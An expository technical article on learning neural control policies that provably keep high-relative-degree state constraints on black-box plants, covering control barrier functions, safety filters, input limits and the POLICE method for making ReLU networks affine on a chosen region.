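# Learning control policies that guarantee high-relative-degree state constraints on black-box systems

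## Hard state constraints, black-box plants and relative degree

Control theory and reinforcement learning both study how to choose actions for a system that changes over time. The plant is the system being controlled, physical or simulated, such as a robot arm, a drone or a landing spacecraft. Its state x is a list of numbers, such as positions and velocities, that is enough to predict what the plant will do given any future inputs. The input u is what the controller can set at each moment, such as a motor torque. A policy is a rule that computes the input from the state, u = π(x). The plant and policy running together form the closed loop. In reinforcement learning, the policy is now usually a neural network, and it improves by trial and error. It acts on the plant, a reward function scores the results, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more reward.

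A policy can score well through thousands of training episodes and still fail in the next one. In their survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) list the usual reasons: neural policies are hard to interpret, and they often behave badly in situations unlike their training data. This is why researchers want proofs about how a policy will behave. One of the simplest guarantees to ask for is that some quantity never passes a limit, for example that an arm's joint never turns past its stop or that a drone stays under a ceiling.

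Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024), in *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems*, give this problem an exact form. The plant obeys ẋ = f(x, u), where the dot means rate of change. It is deterministic, so the same state and input always produce the same motion, but nobody has a formula for f. The quantity with the limit is y = Cx, a weighted sum of the state's components with fixed weights C. The task is to choose the parameters θ of a neural policy π_θ so as to

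maximize E[ ∫₀^∞ γᵗ R(x(t), π_θ(x(t))) dt ]  subject to  y(t) = Cx(t) ≤ y_max for all t ≥ 0.

R is the reward, and γ, at most 1, discounts later rewards. The expectation E averages over random starting states, the only randomness in the problem. The constraint must hold from every starting state, so a policy that crosses the limit even once has failed, however high its average reward. Lower limits fit the same form with the sign reversed (altitude h ≥ 0 becomes −h ≤ 0). A limit on the distance to a round obstacle doesn't fit, because that distance isn't a weighted sum of coordinates.

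### Three strengths of promise

Reinforcement learning methods described as "safe" differ widely in how strongly they ensure safety. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels: soft, probabilistic and hard constraints.

Most work at the soft level uses the constrained Markov decision process, in which every step incurs a cost as well as a reward and the policy must keep the expected total cost at or below a threshold. Suppose the cost is 1 for each step spent beyond the limit and the threshold is 10, with no discounting. A policy that exceeds the limit for 10 steps in every episode meets this constraint, as does one that stays within the limit in nine episodes out of ten and exceeds it for 100 steps in the tenth.

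Bouvier (2024), in *Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, says that methods of this kind only encourage the policy to respect the constraint. That is a little hard on the best-known of them. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, do prove something: after each training update, the expected discounted cost exceeds its threshold by at most

√(2δ) · γ · a / (1 − γ)²,

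where δ caps how far one update may move the policy, and a is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action before the old one resumes. But with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01 this allowance comes to about 1,400 times a. And it concerns an average in any case.

A probabilistic constraint allows violations but limits how often they occur. Its strength depends on whether the probability applies to each step or to a whole episode. Brunke and colleagues apply it to each step, so the constraint must hold with probability at least p at every step. A robot that acts 50 times a second takes 500 steps in a ten-second episode. With p = 0.99, if violations were independent, only 0.7% of such episodes would be free of them. Real violations tend to cluster, so the true share would be higher, but how much higher can't be calculated from the per-step probability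 alone.

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead require the whole trajectory to stay in the safe set with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now the tolerated chance of failure. They show that this differs from a cap on expected cost. The chance of at least one violation cannot exceed the expected number of violating steps, so a policy that averages 0.05 such steps per episode violates the constraint in at most 5% of episodes. But a low chance of violation does not guarantee a low expected number of violating steps. A policy that violates the constraint in 4% of episodes, for 100 steps each time, meets the 5% limit but averages 4 violating steps per episode.

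In their experiments, they trained policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone, using the expected-cost version because the whole-trajectory version tended to stall learning. They acknowledge that the runs did not meet some of the theorem's assumptions, such as the required number of trial runs per update, so the theorem does not guarantee the low violation rates they measured.

A hard state constraint is an inequality that holds at every instant of every trajectory the guarantee covers. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common ways to write a safety constraint. The one closest to a hard constraint requires satisfaction with probability 1 at every step. The survey links it to control barrier functions, which certify that a controller can keep the state inside a safe set.

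Randomness makes this level unattainable in many settings. If the noise is unbounded, no controller can rule out a violation, and *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) calls strict satisfaction at every step impractical for that reason. Disturbances with a known bound are less of an obstacle, since a designer can plan for the worst case. Bouvier and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a deterministic plant.

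*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation is catastrophic, such as a collision or a breach of a power grid's voltage limits. The same review lists drawbacks, including cautious behaviour and the need for an accurate model of the plant, which is unavailable for a black-box system.

### What "black box" can mean

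Bouvier and colleagues call their plant an "implicit black-box", meaning that they can evaluate f but have no formula for it. They liken this to ordinary reinforcement learning, where f is "a simulator or a robot". However, simulators and robots give quite different kinds of access to f, and reinforcement learning theory has separate names for them.

The strongest kind of access is a generative model, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as a simulator that takes any state and action and returns a sample of the next state. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) compares it with two weaker kinds. With a local simulator, the learner can return only to states it has already visited. With plain online access, it can only start episodes from the usual starting states and observe the policy as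 it runs.

A simulator that can save and reload its state already provides local access, as *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) points out. Querying arbitrary states is harder in large problems, where the user may not know which states are possible. It is easy for a pendulum, because any combination of angle and speed is a valid state.

These distinctions matter more for safety guarantees than for ordinary training. Suppose a proof requires the plant's acceleration at a state close to the limit and moving quickly towards it. A generative model can provide this with a single query. With a real robot, someone must first get the machine into that state, and the test may cause the violation the proof was meant to rule out.

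Even modest resets on hardware take time and sometimes human help. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, built a small robot arm that practises two tasks, each undoing the other, so that usually nobody has to reset the scene. The arm still needs about 5 seconds after each attempt to return to its home pose. When they left that step out, a policy that had worked on its own failed five times out of five. In 51 minutes of robot time, divided between two scheduling rules, failed attempts took up 27% of execution time under one rule and 36% under the other, and a person occasionally had to intervene. Resetting the arm to a chosen pose at a chosen speed is much harder than returning it to one familiar pose at rest, as was done here.

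A third situation sometimes goes by the same name: the form of the equations is known and some of the numbers in them are not. A delivery robot with an unweighed parcel obeys Newton's second law, with one unknown mass. This is the territory of adaptive control, which adjusts the controller's parameters as data arrive. Brunke and colleagues write its usual model as

x_{k+1} = f_x(x_k) + f_u(x_k)u_k + f_θ(x_k)θ,

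where k counts time steps. The three functions are known, often from physics, and only the parameter vector θ is missing. (This θ belongs to the plant and has nothing to do with the policy's parameters.) A few measurements can narrow θ down, and the resulting model then applies in states the robot has never visited. Samples from a true black box do not extend in that way unless one assumes something more about f.

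Even the results for true black boxes assume that the designer knows one structural fact, namely which derivative of y the input acts on.

### Relative degree

Two robots move along a straight track with a wall at the end, and y is a robot's position along the track. The first robot takes velocity commands, so ẏ = u, and the second takes acceleration commands, so ÿ = u. The first robot stops as soon as u = 0. The second can change its acceleration at once, but acceleration changes its velocity only over time, and velocity in turn changes its position over time.

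The relative degree r is the number of times one must differentiate y before the input appears. It is 1 for the first robot and 2 for the second.

The textbook definition covers input-affine plants, ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, in which the input enters only as a multiplier of known or unknown functions of the state. Let y = h(x). Westenbroek, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback Linearization for Uncertain Systems via Reinforcement Learning*, go through the derivation. By the chain rule,

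ẏ = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u,

where L_f h, the Lie derivative of h along f, is the gradient of h multiplied by f, and L_g h is the same with g. If L_g h is zero, u has no influence on ẏ, and one differentiates again. The input first shows up in

y^(r) = L_f^r h(x) + L_g L_f^(r−1) h(x)·u.

*Safe Stabilizing Linear Feedback* (2026) defines h as having relative degree r on a set of states if, at every state in the set, L_g L_f^k h = 0 for all k < r − 1 and L_g L_f^(r−1) h ≠ 0. For the second robot, the state is (y, v), with f = (v, 0), g = (0, 1) and h = y. Then L_g h = 0, L_f h = v and L_g L_f h = 1, so r = 2.

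Plenty of plants are not input-affine. One of the examples in Bouvier and colleagues is a landing space shuttle whose lift varies with sin²α·cos α, where the input α is the angle at which the craft meets the air. For general dynamics ẋ = f(x, u) they define r as the smallest p for which ∂y^(p)/∂u is nonzero at every state. Here is the first step. Since y = Cx, we have ẏ = C f(x, u), and r ≥ 2 means that C ∂f/∂u = 0. Differentiating once more gives

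ÿ = C (∂f/∂x) f + C (∂f/∂u) u̇.

The last term vanishes, so ÿ depends on the state and the input but not on the input's rate of change. The derivatives ẏ up to y^(r−1), which the input cannot change instantly, are called generalized inertia because they keep y changing whatever the policy does at that instant.

The words "at every state" matter in both definitions. Suppose a car's only input is steering, and y is its sideways position on the road. At constant speed v, its sideways acceleration ÿ is v² times the curvature of the turn times the cosine of the heading angle. Steering therefore affects ÿ when the car is moving but not when it is stopped, so the relative degree doesn't exist on a set of states that includes both cases. *Rectified Control Barrier Functions for High-Order Safety Constraints* (2024) uses the term "weak relative degree" when the input's effect disappears at some states.

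Relative degree depends on both the constraint and the plant. For a vehicle driven by a force, a speed limit has relative degree 1 and a minimum distance to the vehicle ahead has relative degree 2, as Xiao and Belta (2019) show in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*.

The relative degree r can usually be worked out from elementary physics, without the plant's equations. Westenbroek and colleagues point out that a motor's torque produces an acceleration in the joints of a robot arm, even if nobody knows how much acceleration per unit of torque. So a limit on a joint's angle has r = 2, whatever the friction or the load. Bouvier and colleagues rely on this argument when they treat r as known for a plant that is otherwise a black box.

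The argument is sound, but the relative degree r depends on what counts as the input. If the motor needs time to build up torque, the command sets the rate at which torque changes, and r becomes 3. The same problem arises with velocity commands, such as those the drone policy of Mestres and colleagues sends to an onboard controller. If the drone matched each command exactly, a position limit would have r = 1. But if its velocity v lags behind the command u, say v̇ = (u − v)/τ with a lag of τ seconds, r is 2. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, compare assuming direct velocity control to assuming infinite force. They write that assuming direct velocity control may be adequate at low speed but generally is not for fast, dynamic motion.

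### Which states can still be saved

The acceleration-commanded robot, which control engineers call the double integrator, is enough to show what changes at relative degree 2. Let it be a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s towards a limit, with brakes that can slow it by at most u_max = 5 m/s². Stopping takes 10/5 = 2 seconds. The average speed over that time is 5 m/s, so the vehicle covers 10 metres, or in general ẏ²/(2u_max). It can stop in time only if this distance fits into the space that remains:

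ẏ² ≤ 2·u_max·(y_max − y)  whenever ẏ > 0.

Chen and colleagues use the same stopping-distance formula as their opening example. If the vehicle is 9 metres from the limit at the same speed of 10 m/s, it still satisfies y ≤ y_max but can no longer stop in time. Under full braking, it stays within the limit for more than a second, then crosses it at about 3.2 m/s, since its squared speed there is 100 − 2·5·9 = 10. At 20 m/s, the vehicle must begin full braking at least 40 metres before the limit.

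Better brakes shrink the set of doomed states but cannot empty it. At y = y_max with ẏ > 0 the limit gives way immediately, however strong the brakes, because no finite force changes a velocity in zero time. The velocity-commanded robot has no such states. It sets u = 0 and stays where it is. (Relative degree 1 isn't always this comfortable: a boat with a weak engine in a strong current has r = 1 for its position and may still drift over the line.)

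When the relative degree r is 2 or higher, no policy can protect every state that currently satisfies the constraint. *Small-Gain Theorem for Safety Verification under High-Relative-Degree Constraints* (2022) notes that the path of the constrained quantity also depends on the starting values of its derivatives, and therefore requires trajectories to start in a smaller part of the safe set. More derivatives matter as r increases, so at r = 3 the starting acceleration matters as well as the starting speed.

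The optimization problem that Bouvier and colleagues pose has no solution if there is any positive chance that an episode starts in a state from which violation is unavoidable, because no policy can then satisfy "y(t) ≤ y_max for all t ≥ 0". Their theorem is narrower than the problem statement. It covers trajectories that enter a chosen region next to the limit with an approach speed below a certain value. Any valid guarantee for such constraints must also specify the states it covers.

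### Invariant sets and polytopes

Safe starting states are usually described using a forward invariant set, which is a set of states that closed-loop trajectories never leave once inside. If every state in the set also satisfies y ≤ y_max, a trajectory that starts there always satisfies the constraint.

For the double integrator, the states that pass the stopping-distance test and have y ≤ y_max form such a set, provided the policy brakes fully whenever the test holds with equality. Under full braking, ẏ² changes at the rate 2ẏÿ = −2u_max·ẏ. The right-hand side of the test, 2u_max(y_max − y), changes at the same rate, so a state on the edge stays on the edge until the vehicle stops. No policy can make the full set y ≤ y_max forward invariant here, because the vehicle can reach the boundary while still moving. Breeden and Panagou (2021), in *High Relative Degree Control Barrier Functions Under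 Input Constraints*, therefore look for a smaller set inside the constraint set that a limited input can make forward invariant.

Few plants are this simple. The standard way to compute the largest such set for a general nonlinear system is to solve a Hamilton–Jacobi partial differential equation, but Chen and colleagues report that this typically becomes unworkable beyond four state dimensions. It also requires f, which is unknown for a black box, so one needs a set simple enough to check with a modest number of queries.

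Polytopes are good candidates. A polytope is a bounded region with flat sides, such as a triangle in two dimensions or a box in three, and its vertices are its corners. Every point in it is a convex combination of the vertices, which means a weighted average whose weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. Measure the vehicle's position so that y_max = 0, and take the triangle with these vertices, written as (position, speed):

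- (−20 m, 0 m/s)
- (−20 m, 10 m/s)
- (0 m, 0 m/s)

The state 10 metres before the limit at 2.5 m/s lies inside it and equals ¼ of the first vertex plus ¼ of the second plus ½ of the third.

This is useful for affine functions, which have the form q(x) = ax + b. Since the weights add up to 1, the value of q at a weighted average of the vertices is the same weighted average of its values at the vertices. So if q ≤ 0 at all three corners of the triangle, then q ≤ 0 at every state in the triangle. If we know that q is affine, we can check this condition with three evaluations, without knowing the formula for q.

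Without that knowledge, the shortcut fails. The function ẏ(10 − ẏ) is zero at all three vertices but equals 18.75 at the state in the example. Real plants are rarely affine, and neural networks generally aren't either, so a guarantee based on vertices has to account for non-affine behavior in both.

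## High-order control barrier functions with a known model

A designer who knows the plant's equations can describe a safe set with a function instead of a polytope. A control barrier function (CBF) is a function h of the state that is nonnegative on the safe set, such as h = y_max − y for a limit on position. The controller only has to stop h from falling too fast as it nears zero.

For an input-affine plant, ḣ = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u. Gessow, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions*, call h a CBF if every state in the set has some input u for which

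L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u > −α(h(x)).

Here α is a continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, usually α(h) = kh with gain k > 0. A controller that satisfies this inequality (the non-strict form, ≥, is enough) may let h fall quickly while h is large, but not at all once h = 0. With α(h) = kh, h(t) never drops below h(0)e^(−kt).

For the robot that takes velocity commands, ḣ = −u, so the condition is u ≤ k(y_max − y). With k = 1, the robot may approach at up to 4 m/s when it is 4 metres from the wall and up to 1 m/s when it is 1 metre away.

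For the robot that takes acceleration commands, ḣ = −ẏ, and the condition becomes ẏ ≤ k(y_max − y). The input does not appear in this inequality, so the controller cannot change whether it holds at that instant. Whenever r is 2 or more, L_g h = 0, so the condition permits every input at some states and no input at others.

### The chain of functions

The usual way out is to treat the leftover inequality as a new constraint and differentiate again. In *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, Xiao and Belta define

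ψ₀ = h,  ψᵢ = dψᵢ₋₁/dt + αᵢ(ψᵢ₋₁)  for i = 1, …, r.

The functions ψ₀ to ψᵣ₋₁ depend only on the state, and the input first appears in ψᵣ. The function h is a high-order CBF (HOCBF) if, at every state where ψ₀, …, ψᵣ₋₁ are all nonnegative, some input makes ψᵣ ≥ 0. This inequality is linear in u, with coefficient L_g L_f^(r−1) h(x).

The theorem covers trajectories that start where ψ₀, …, ψᵣ₋₁ are all nonnegative. If the controller always satisfies ψᵣ ≥ 0 and its output is Lipschitz continuous, meaning it changes at a bounded rate, those functions stay nonnegative. Since ψ₀ is h, the original constraint h ≥ 0 also holds.

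The proof for r = 2 applies the same argument twice, first to ψ₁ and then to h. If ψ₁ started nonnegative and later became negative, there would be a last moment when it was zero. After that moment ψ₁ would be negative, so −α₂(ψ₁) would be positive, and the condition ψ₂ ≥ 0 would make dψ₁/dt positive. But ψ₁ can't become negative by rising from zero, so it stays nonnegative. Since ψ₁ ≥ 0 means dh/dt ≥ −α₁(h), the same argument shows that h stays nonnegative too.

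This argument uses the inequality at states just outside the set, so *High-order Barrier Functions* (2021) imposes it on a slightly larger open set. The paper also avoids Nagumo's theorem, the standard tool for such proofs, because the theorem requires trajectories to continue forever. They may not if the filter's input grows without bound, as an example below shows.

The starting condition ψ₁ ≥ 0 limits how fast the system can initially approach the constraint boundary. A steeper α₁ allows a faster initial approach. For r = 2, Xiao and Belta note that some α₁ satisfies the condition unless h is already zero and decreasing, in which case no controller can prevent a violation.

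When every αᵢ is linear, αᵢ(s) = kᵢs, h is an exponential CBF. For r = 2 the condition reads

ḧ + (k₁ + k₂)ḣ + k₁k₂h ≥ 0.

*Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) notes that when the condition holds with equality, it describes an overdamped second-order system with roots −k₁ and −k₂, so h settles towards zero without overshooting it. *Adaptive Override Control under High-Relative-Degree Nonovershooting Constraints* (Lyu, Krstic and colleagues, 2025) traces the same chain to a 2006 method for tracking a target without overshooting it, which is older than the name "high-order control barrier function".

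For the double integrator, h = y_max − y, ḣ = −ẏ and ḧ = −u, so the condition becomes

u ≤ k₁k₂(y_max − y) − (k₁ + k₂)ẏ.

If k₁ = k₂ = 1, y_max = 10 metres, and the robot is at y = 6 moving at ẏ = 3 m/s, then ψ₁ = 4 − 3 = 1, so the state is inside the certified set. The rule requires u ≤ 4 − 6 = −2, so the robot must brake at 2 m/s² or more. If it brakes exactly as hard as the rule requires at every moment, its distance from the limit after t seconds is (4 + t)e^(−t) metres, which is 0.35 metres after 3 seconds and never reaches zero. Braking at a constant 1.125 m/s² would also have stopped the robot in time, so the rule with these gains brakes harder at first than it needs to.

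### A filter around a learned policy

A neural policy trained for reward might propose u = +1 in that state. A safety filter replaces the proposal with the nearest input that satisfies the condition:

minimize ‖u − π_θ(x)‖²  subject to  ψᵣ(x, u) ≥ 0.

This is a quadratic program, an optimization problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, and a controller can solve it afresh at every time step. In the example, the filter changes +1 to −2 but leaves a proposal of −3 alone. With several inputs and one constraint, written a·u ≤ b, the solution is still a single formula. If the proposal π violates the constraint, the filter returns

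u = π − a·(a·π − b)/‖a‖².

Lyu and colleagues contrast this approach with older schemes that override the policy whenever the state enters a danger zone near the limit. The quadratic program compares the proposed action with the bound, so it does not override a policy that already brakes hard enough, even right up to the limit.

The theorem assumes that the inequality holds at every instant. In their cruise-control simulations, Xiao and Belta solved the program every 0.1 seconds and held the input constant in between, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover those intervals.

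A designer can add the filter to a policy after training, but the policy will not have learned to work with it. Alternatively, the designer can make the filter the last layer of the network and train through it. Each training update then requires differentiating the quadratic program's solution at every time step of every simulated trajectory, which takes a lot of computation. According to *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions* (Li, Kan and colleagues, 2026), earlier work of this kind typically stopped at 16 state dimensions.

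They reduce the computation in two ways. First, their solver finds the filtered input by repeating two projections that take little compute, one onto the constraint equations and one that keeps the slack in each constraint nonnegative. Second, they differentiate only the last repetition, replacing the large matrix inverse in the exact derivative with the identity matrix. The resulting gradient is approximate, but they prove that it still gives a descent direction under a list of assumptions.

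The experiments used robots that had to reach targets while avoiding two or three obstacles. The single integrators take velocity commands, so their relative degree r is 1, while the double integrators and quadcopters need the high-order chain. The baseline was CVXPY Layers, a standard tool that computes the derivative from the optimization program's optimality conditions.

| Test problem | States / inputs | Peak GPU memory, new method | Peak GPU memory, CVXPY Layers | Did CVXPY Layers train? |
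|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 single integrators | 150 / 150 | 565 MB | 122 MB | yes |
| 1 double integrator | 4 / 2 | 23 MB | 29 MB | yes |
| 6 double integrators | 24 / 12 | 36 MB | 40 MB | yes |
| 5 quadcopters | 60 / 20 | 38 MB | 113 MB | only with relaxed constraints |
| 30 quadcopters | 360 / 120 | 235 MB | 2,240 MB | no |
| 100 quadcopters | 1,200 / 400 | 1,998 MB | over the 16 GB cap | no |

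Only the new method trained on all six problems. CVXPY Layers was often better at reaching the targets on the small problems. For one double integrator, CVXPY Layers had a final cost of 0.0013, compared with 0.0049 for the new method, but its running cost was higher, at 0.23 compared with 0.14.

The relaxation that worked for the five quadcopters lets the filter violate a constraint with a penalty of 10,000 per unit of violation. The program therefore always has a solution, but the constraint is no longer hard.

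The smallest barrier value stayed above zero in every trajectory that Li and colleagues report for the new method. These trajectories were simulated in 0.2-second steps using the same equations as the filter, so they do not test how the filter handles model error. The convergence proof also does not fully cover the experiments. It assumes that the rows of the constraint matrix are linearly independent, but one double integrator with two inputs and three obstacles gives a matrix with three rows and two columns, whose rows cannot be independent. This affects the training theory but not the barrier argument.

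### Where the equations enter

The filter needs the numbers a and b at the current state, and they come from Lie derivatives. For r = 2 these are L_g L_f h and L_f² h, the parts of ḧ that do and don't multiply the input. The car in Xiao and Belta's simulations has mass m, resistance F(v) and a driving force u. With equal gains p, and a car ahead at constant speed, the constraint is

u ≤ F(v) + m(2pḣ + p²h).

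The filter needs the mass and the resistance curve to evaluate the right-hand side. If a vehicle weighs 25% more than the model assumes, a braking force meant to produce a deceleration of 2 m/s² produces only 1.6 m/s², and the proof no longer applies. For a black-box plant, the designer can't write down the constraint without a substitute for f and g, such as a learned model.

The quadratic program also relies on the plant being affine in the input. *Singular Perturbations for Control Systems Safety* (2026) defines a CBF for general dynamics ẋ = f(x, u), but the permitted inputs then need not lie on one side of a flat boundary. For the landing shuttle, the input is an angle a, and lift varies with sin²a·cos a. If the filter must hold this quantity at or below 0.3 to stay under a ceiling, the permitted angles between 0° and 90° are those below about 38° and those above about 70°. When the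 policy's proposal moves from 54° to 55°, the nearest permitted angle jumps from about 38° to about 70°.

The standard fix is to add an integrator, which makes u part of the state and lets the controller choose its rate of change, v = u̇. The enlarged plant is affine in v for any f, so the quadratic program works again. However, the new input appears one derivative later, so a limit with r = 2 becomes one with r = 3 and the chain gains another function. The initial value of u must also be acceptable, and any limits on u become state constraints. *Rectified Control Barrier Functions for High-Order Safety Constraints* adds that extending the inputs this way obscures the original ones, which makes control effort harder to analyse or minimize.

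A further problem for the shuttle is that v drops out of the constraint when a is about 54.7°. The coefficient of v contains the derivative of sin²a·cos a, which is zero at that angle. Lift peaks there, so changing a slightly has no first-order effect on lift.

### When the input's coefficient vanishes

This can happen even to the double integrator, with no added integrator. Lanza, Köhler and colleagues (2026), in *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems*, consider a position y that must stay between −1 and 1, and try the natural function h = ½(1 − y²). Its derivatives are

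ḣ = −yẏ,  ḧ = −ẏ² − yu.

The coefficient of u is −y, which is zero in the middle of the interval. There the HOCBF condition reduces to ẏ² ≤ α₂(α₁(½)). With unit gains, no input satisfies it if the robot crosses the middle faster than 0.71 m/s. Yet the middle is the position farthest from both limits, and ψ₁ is positive there at any speed, so the state belongs to the set where some input must satisfy the condition. Other choices of α₁ and α₂ can raise the speed above which the condition fails, but it always fails at some speed.

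The filter goes wrong near the middle because it divides by ‖a‖², which tends to zero there. *Rectified Control Barrier Functions* works through the same example and shows that, at high enough speed, the filter's input grows without bound as the robot nears the middle, and the trajectory ceases to exist after a finite time.

Lanza and colleagues then argue that no other choice of h has relative degree 2 everywhere. Such an h would have to depend on position alone, because if it depended on velocity, the input u would already appear in ḣ. It would also have to be nonnegative between the limits and at most zero beyond them, so it would have a turning point somewhere between them. At that point its slope, which is the coefficient of u in ḧ, would be zero.

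The argument is correct, but it assumes a definition that requires relative degree 2 at every state. *Neural Barriers* (2026) requires it only on some nonempty subset, and Gessow and colleagues require only that the input's coefficient be nonzero somewhere. Under those definitions, h = 1 − y⁴ qualifies. At y = 0 its slope and curvature both vanish, so ψ₂ = α₂(α₁(1)), which is positive at any speed. Everywhere else the coefficient −4y³ is nonzero, so a large enough input can make ψ₂ nonnegative.

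The condition can require much harder braking than is needed to stay within the limit. At y = 0.2 and ẏ = 3 m/s, with unit gains, it requires braking at about 110 m/s², although 5.6 m/s² would stop the robot in time. Larger gains only move this problem to higher speeds. The looser definition therefore admits a barrier function here, but one that is impractical to run on a motor.

For this robot there is a simpler remedy, which is to use two functions, 1 − y and 1 + y. The coefficients of u are then −1 and +1 and never vanish. With unit gains the two conditions together are

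−(1 + y) − 2ẏ ≤ u ≤ (1 − y) − 2ẏ,

an interval that always has width 2. The certified set is smaller, since it includes only speeds up to the distance left to the limit ahead. The counterexample therefore does no damage to a single affine limit y ≤ y_max. It matters for constraints that don't split into a few affine ones, such as the one Lanza and colleagues study, where a vector of outputs must stay within a given distance of a moving target. Their own repair builds a different barrier function from funnel control, a method that does without the plant's equations.

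*Rectified Control Barrier Functions* offers a repair for known equations. It replaces h by

H = h − ReLU(−γ(ḣ + α(h))),

where ReLU(s) is the larger of s and 0, and γ is an increasing function such as γ(s) = s|s|. While ḣ ≥ −α(h), the second term is zero and H equals h. If h is falling faster than that, H subtracts a penalty that grows with the shortfall. The penalty contains ḣ, so H depends on velocity and the input appears in its first derivative. The theorem requires ḣ ≥ −α(h) only at states where the input's coefficient vanishes. In the example ḣ = 0 in the middle of the interval, so the requirement holds there at every speed.

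The result is an ordinary CBF, so existing results on robustness apply to it directly. Backstepping, an older method, also produces an ordinary CBF, but it requires the system's equations to have a particular layered structure, and its safe set is smaller in this example.

The test case was an aircraft whose pitch angle was limited equally in both directions, so that the coefficient vanishes at zero pitch. The HOCBF filter's input tended to minus infinity as the pitch approached zero, and its solution broke down after about 10.9 seconds. With the rectified filter, the aircraft passed through zero pitch and stayed within its limits. According to the paper, though, a badly tuned rectified filter can produce large inputs, and the theorems assume that the control input is unlimited.

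### Input limits

Without bounds on u, the basic HOCBF definition makes the same assumption, which real brakes don't satisfy. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) criticize the chain in *Optimal Safety Control using High-Order Control Barrier Functions* for certifying a much smaller set than the original constraint set. Some of that loss is unavoidable when r is 2 or more, but when inputs are limited, the certified set can also be too large.

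For a vehicle that can brake at 5 m/s², the chain with unit gains certifies approach speeds in m/s up to the remaining distance in metres. The true maximum is √(10 × distance). At 2 metres, the chain allows only 2 m/s, although the vehicle could stop from about 4.5 m/s. At 40 metres, it allows 40 m/s, twice the speed from which the vehicle could stop. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) shows a similar overestimate for a vehicle that must stay on a drivable area, where the HOCBF set includes many states from which the vehicle cannot stay safe.

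In such states the quadratic program may have no solution once the brake limit is added. At 20 metres and 18 m/s, the condition requires braking at 16 m/s², and the vehicle could not stop in time anyway because it needs 32 metres. At 8 metres and 7.5 m/s, the condition requires 7 m/s², so the program again has no solution, although full braking would stop the vehicle within 5.6 metres.

Xiao and Belta's remedy is to multiply each αᵢ by a small enough penalty factor p. In their simulation, a car travelling at 20 m/s started 100 metres behind another travelling at 13.89 m/s, with braking limited to 0.4g. The conflict did not occur at p = 1 for linear αᵢ or at p = 0.02 for quadratic αᵢ. Different starting conditions may need other values.

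For the double integrator with equal gains k, one can calculate a safe k. Inside the certified set, the condition never requires more braking than k² times the distance left. If the vehicle is never more than 80 metres from the limit, k = 0.25 keeps the required braking within 5 m/s², so the program always has a solution. But at 10 metres from the limit, the vehicle may then approach at no more than 2.5 m/s, although its brakes could stop it from 10 m/s.

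## Neural policies affine on a chosen region, and the guarantee for relative degree one

Without equations, a designer can't compute the coefficients that a barrier-function filter needs, but can still query the plant at a few states. The vertices of a polytope would be enough if the closed loop were affine there, but either the policy or the plant can make it non-affine. The designer can change only the policy, so POLICEd RL, a method from 2024, makes the policy exactly affine next to the limit and leaves a margin for the plant's deviation from affine behavior.

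### Why a ReLU network is affine in pieces

A ReLU network is a stack of layers, each containing units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant, its bias. The result z is the unit's pre-activation, and the ReLU function replaces it with zero if it is negative.

In a region of inputs where no unit's z changes sign, each unit either passes on an affine function or outputs zero, so the whole network is affine there. Its slope can change only where some unit switches on or off. For example, a network with a single unit whose z is 2x − 0.5 is flat up to x = 0.25 and has slope 2 after that.

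The activation pattern is the list of which units are on. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) explains that the inputs sharing a pattern form a convex polytope, and that each polytope has its own affine function. An ordinary trained policy may have many of these polytopes near the limit, with borders that the designer did not choose. Good behaviour at the corners of a region would then not guarantee good behaviour inside it.

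### POLICE, one layer at a time

Balestriero and LeCun (2022), in *POLICE*, give a way to keep all those borders out of a region the user picks. (The name stands for Provably Optimal LInear Constraint Enforcement.) The user describes the region by its vertices. For each layer in turn, the algorithm does the following:

1. Compute every unit's pre-activation at every vertex.
2. Give each unit one sign by majority vote among the vertices, with ties going to positive.
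3. Shift the unit's bias by the smallest amount that removes the disagreement. If the chosen sign is s = ±1 and the values at the vertices are z₁, …, z_P, the shift is s times the largest of 0, −s·z₁, …, −s·z_P.
4. Apply the ReLU and pass the vertices' new values on to the next layer.

For example, the unit 2x − 0.5 has values −0.5 and 1.5 at the two vertices of the region [0, 1]. The vote is tied, so the sign is positive, and the shift is 0.5. The unit becomes 2x, with values 0 and 2. This moves its kink from x = 0.25 to x = 0, the edge of the region, so its output is 2x throughout [0, 1].

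Suppose the next layer computes 1.5 − h, where h is the first unit's output. At the vertices, h is 0 and 2, which gives 1.5 and −0.5, so this unit also needs a shift of 0.5. The network's output is now 2 − 2x on the region. It is 2 everywhere to the left of 0 and 0 everywhere to the right of 1, so its slope still changes, but only at the edges of the region.

This works because the first layer's pre-activations are affine in the input, so a pre-activation with the same sign at every vertex has that sign throughout the region. When this holds for all of them, the first layer is affine on the region. The second layer's pre-activations are then affine there too, and the same argument applies to each later layer.

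Matching signs are sufficient but not strictly necessary, though Balestriero and LeCun call them both. Two units can switch at the same place and cancel out; for example, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) equals z for every z. The guarantee relies only on sufficiency.

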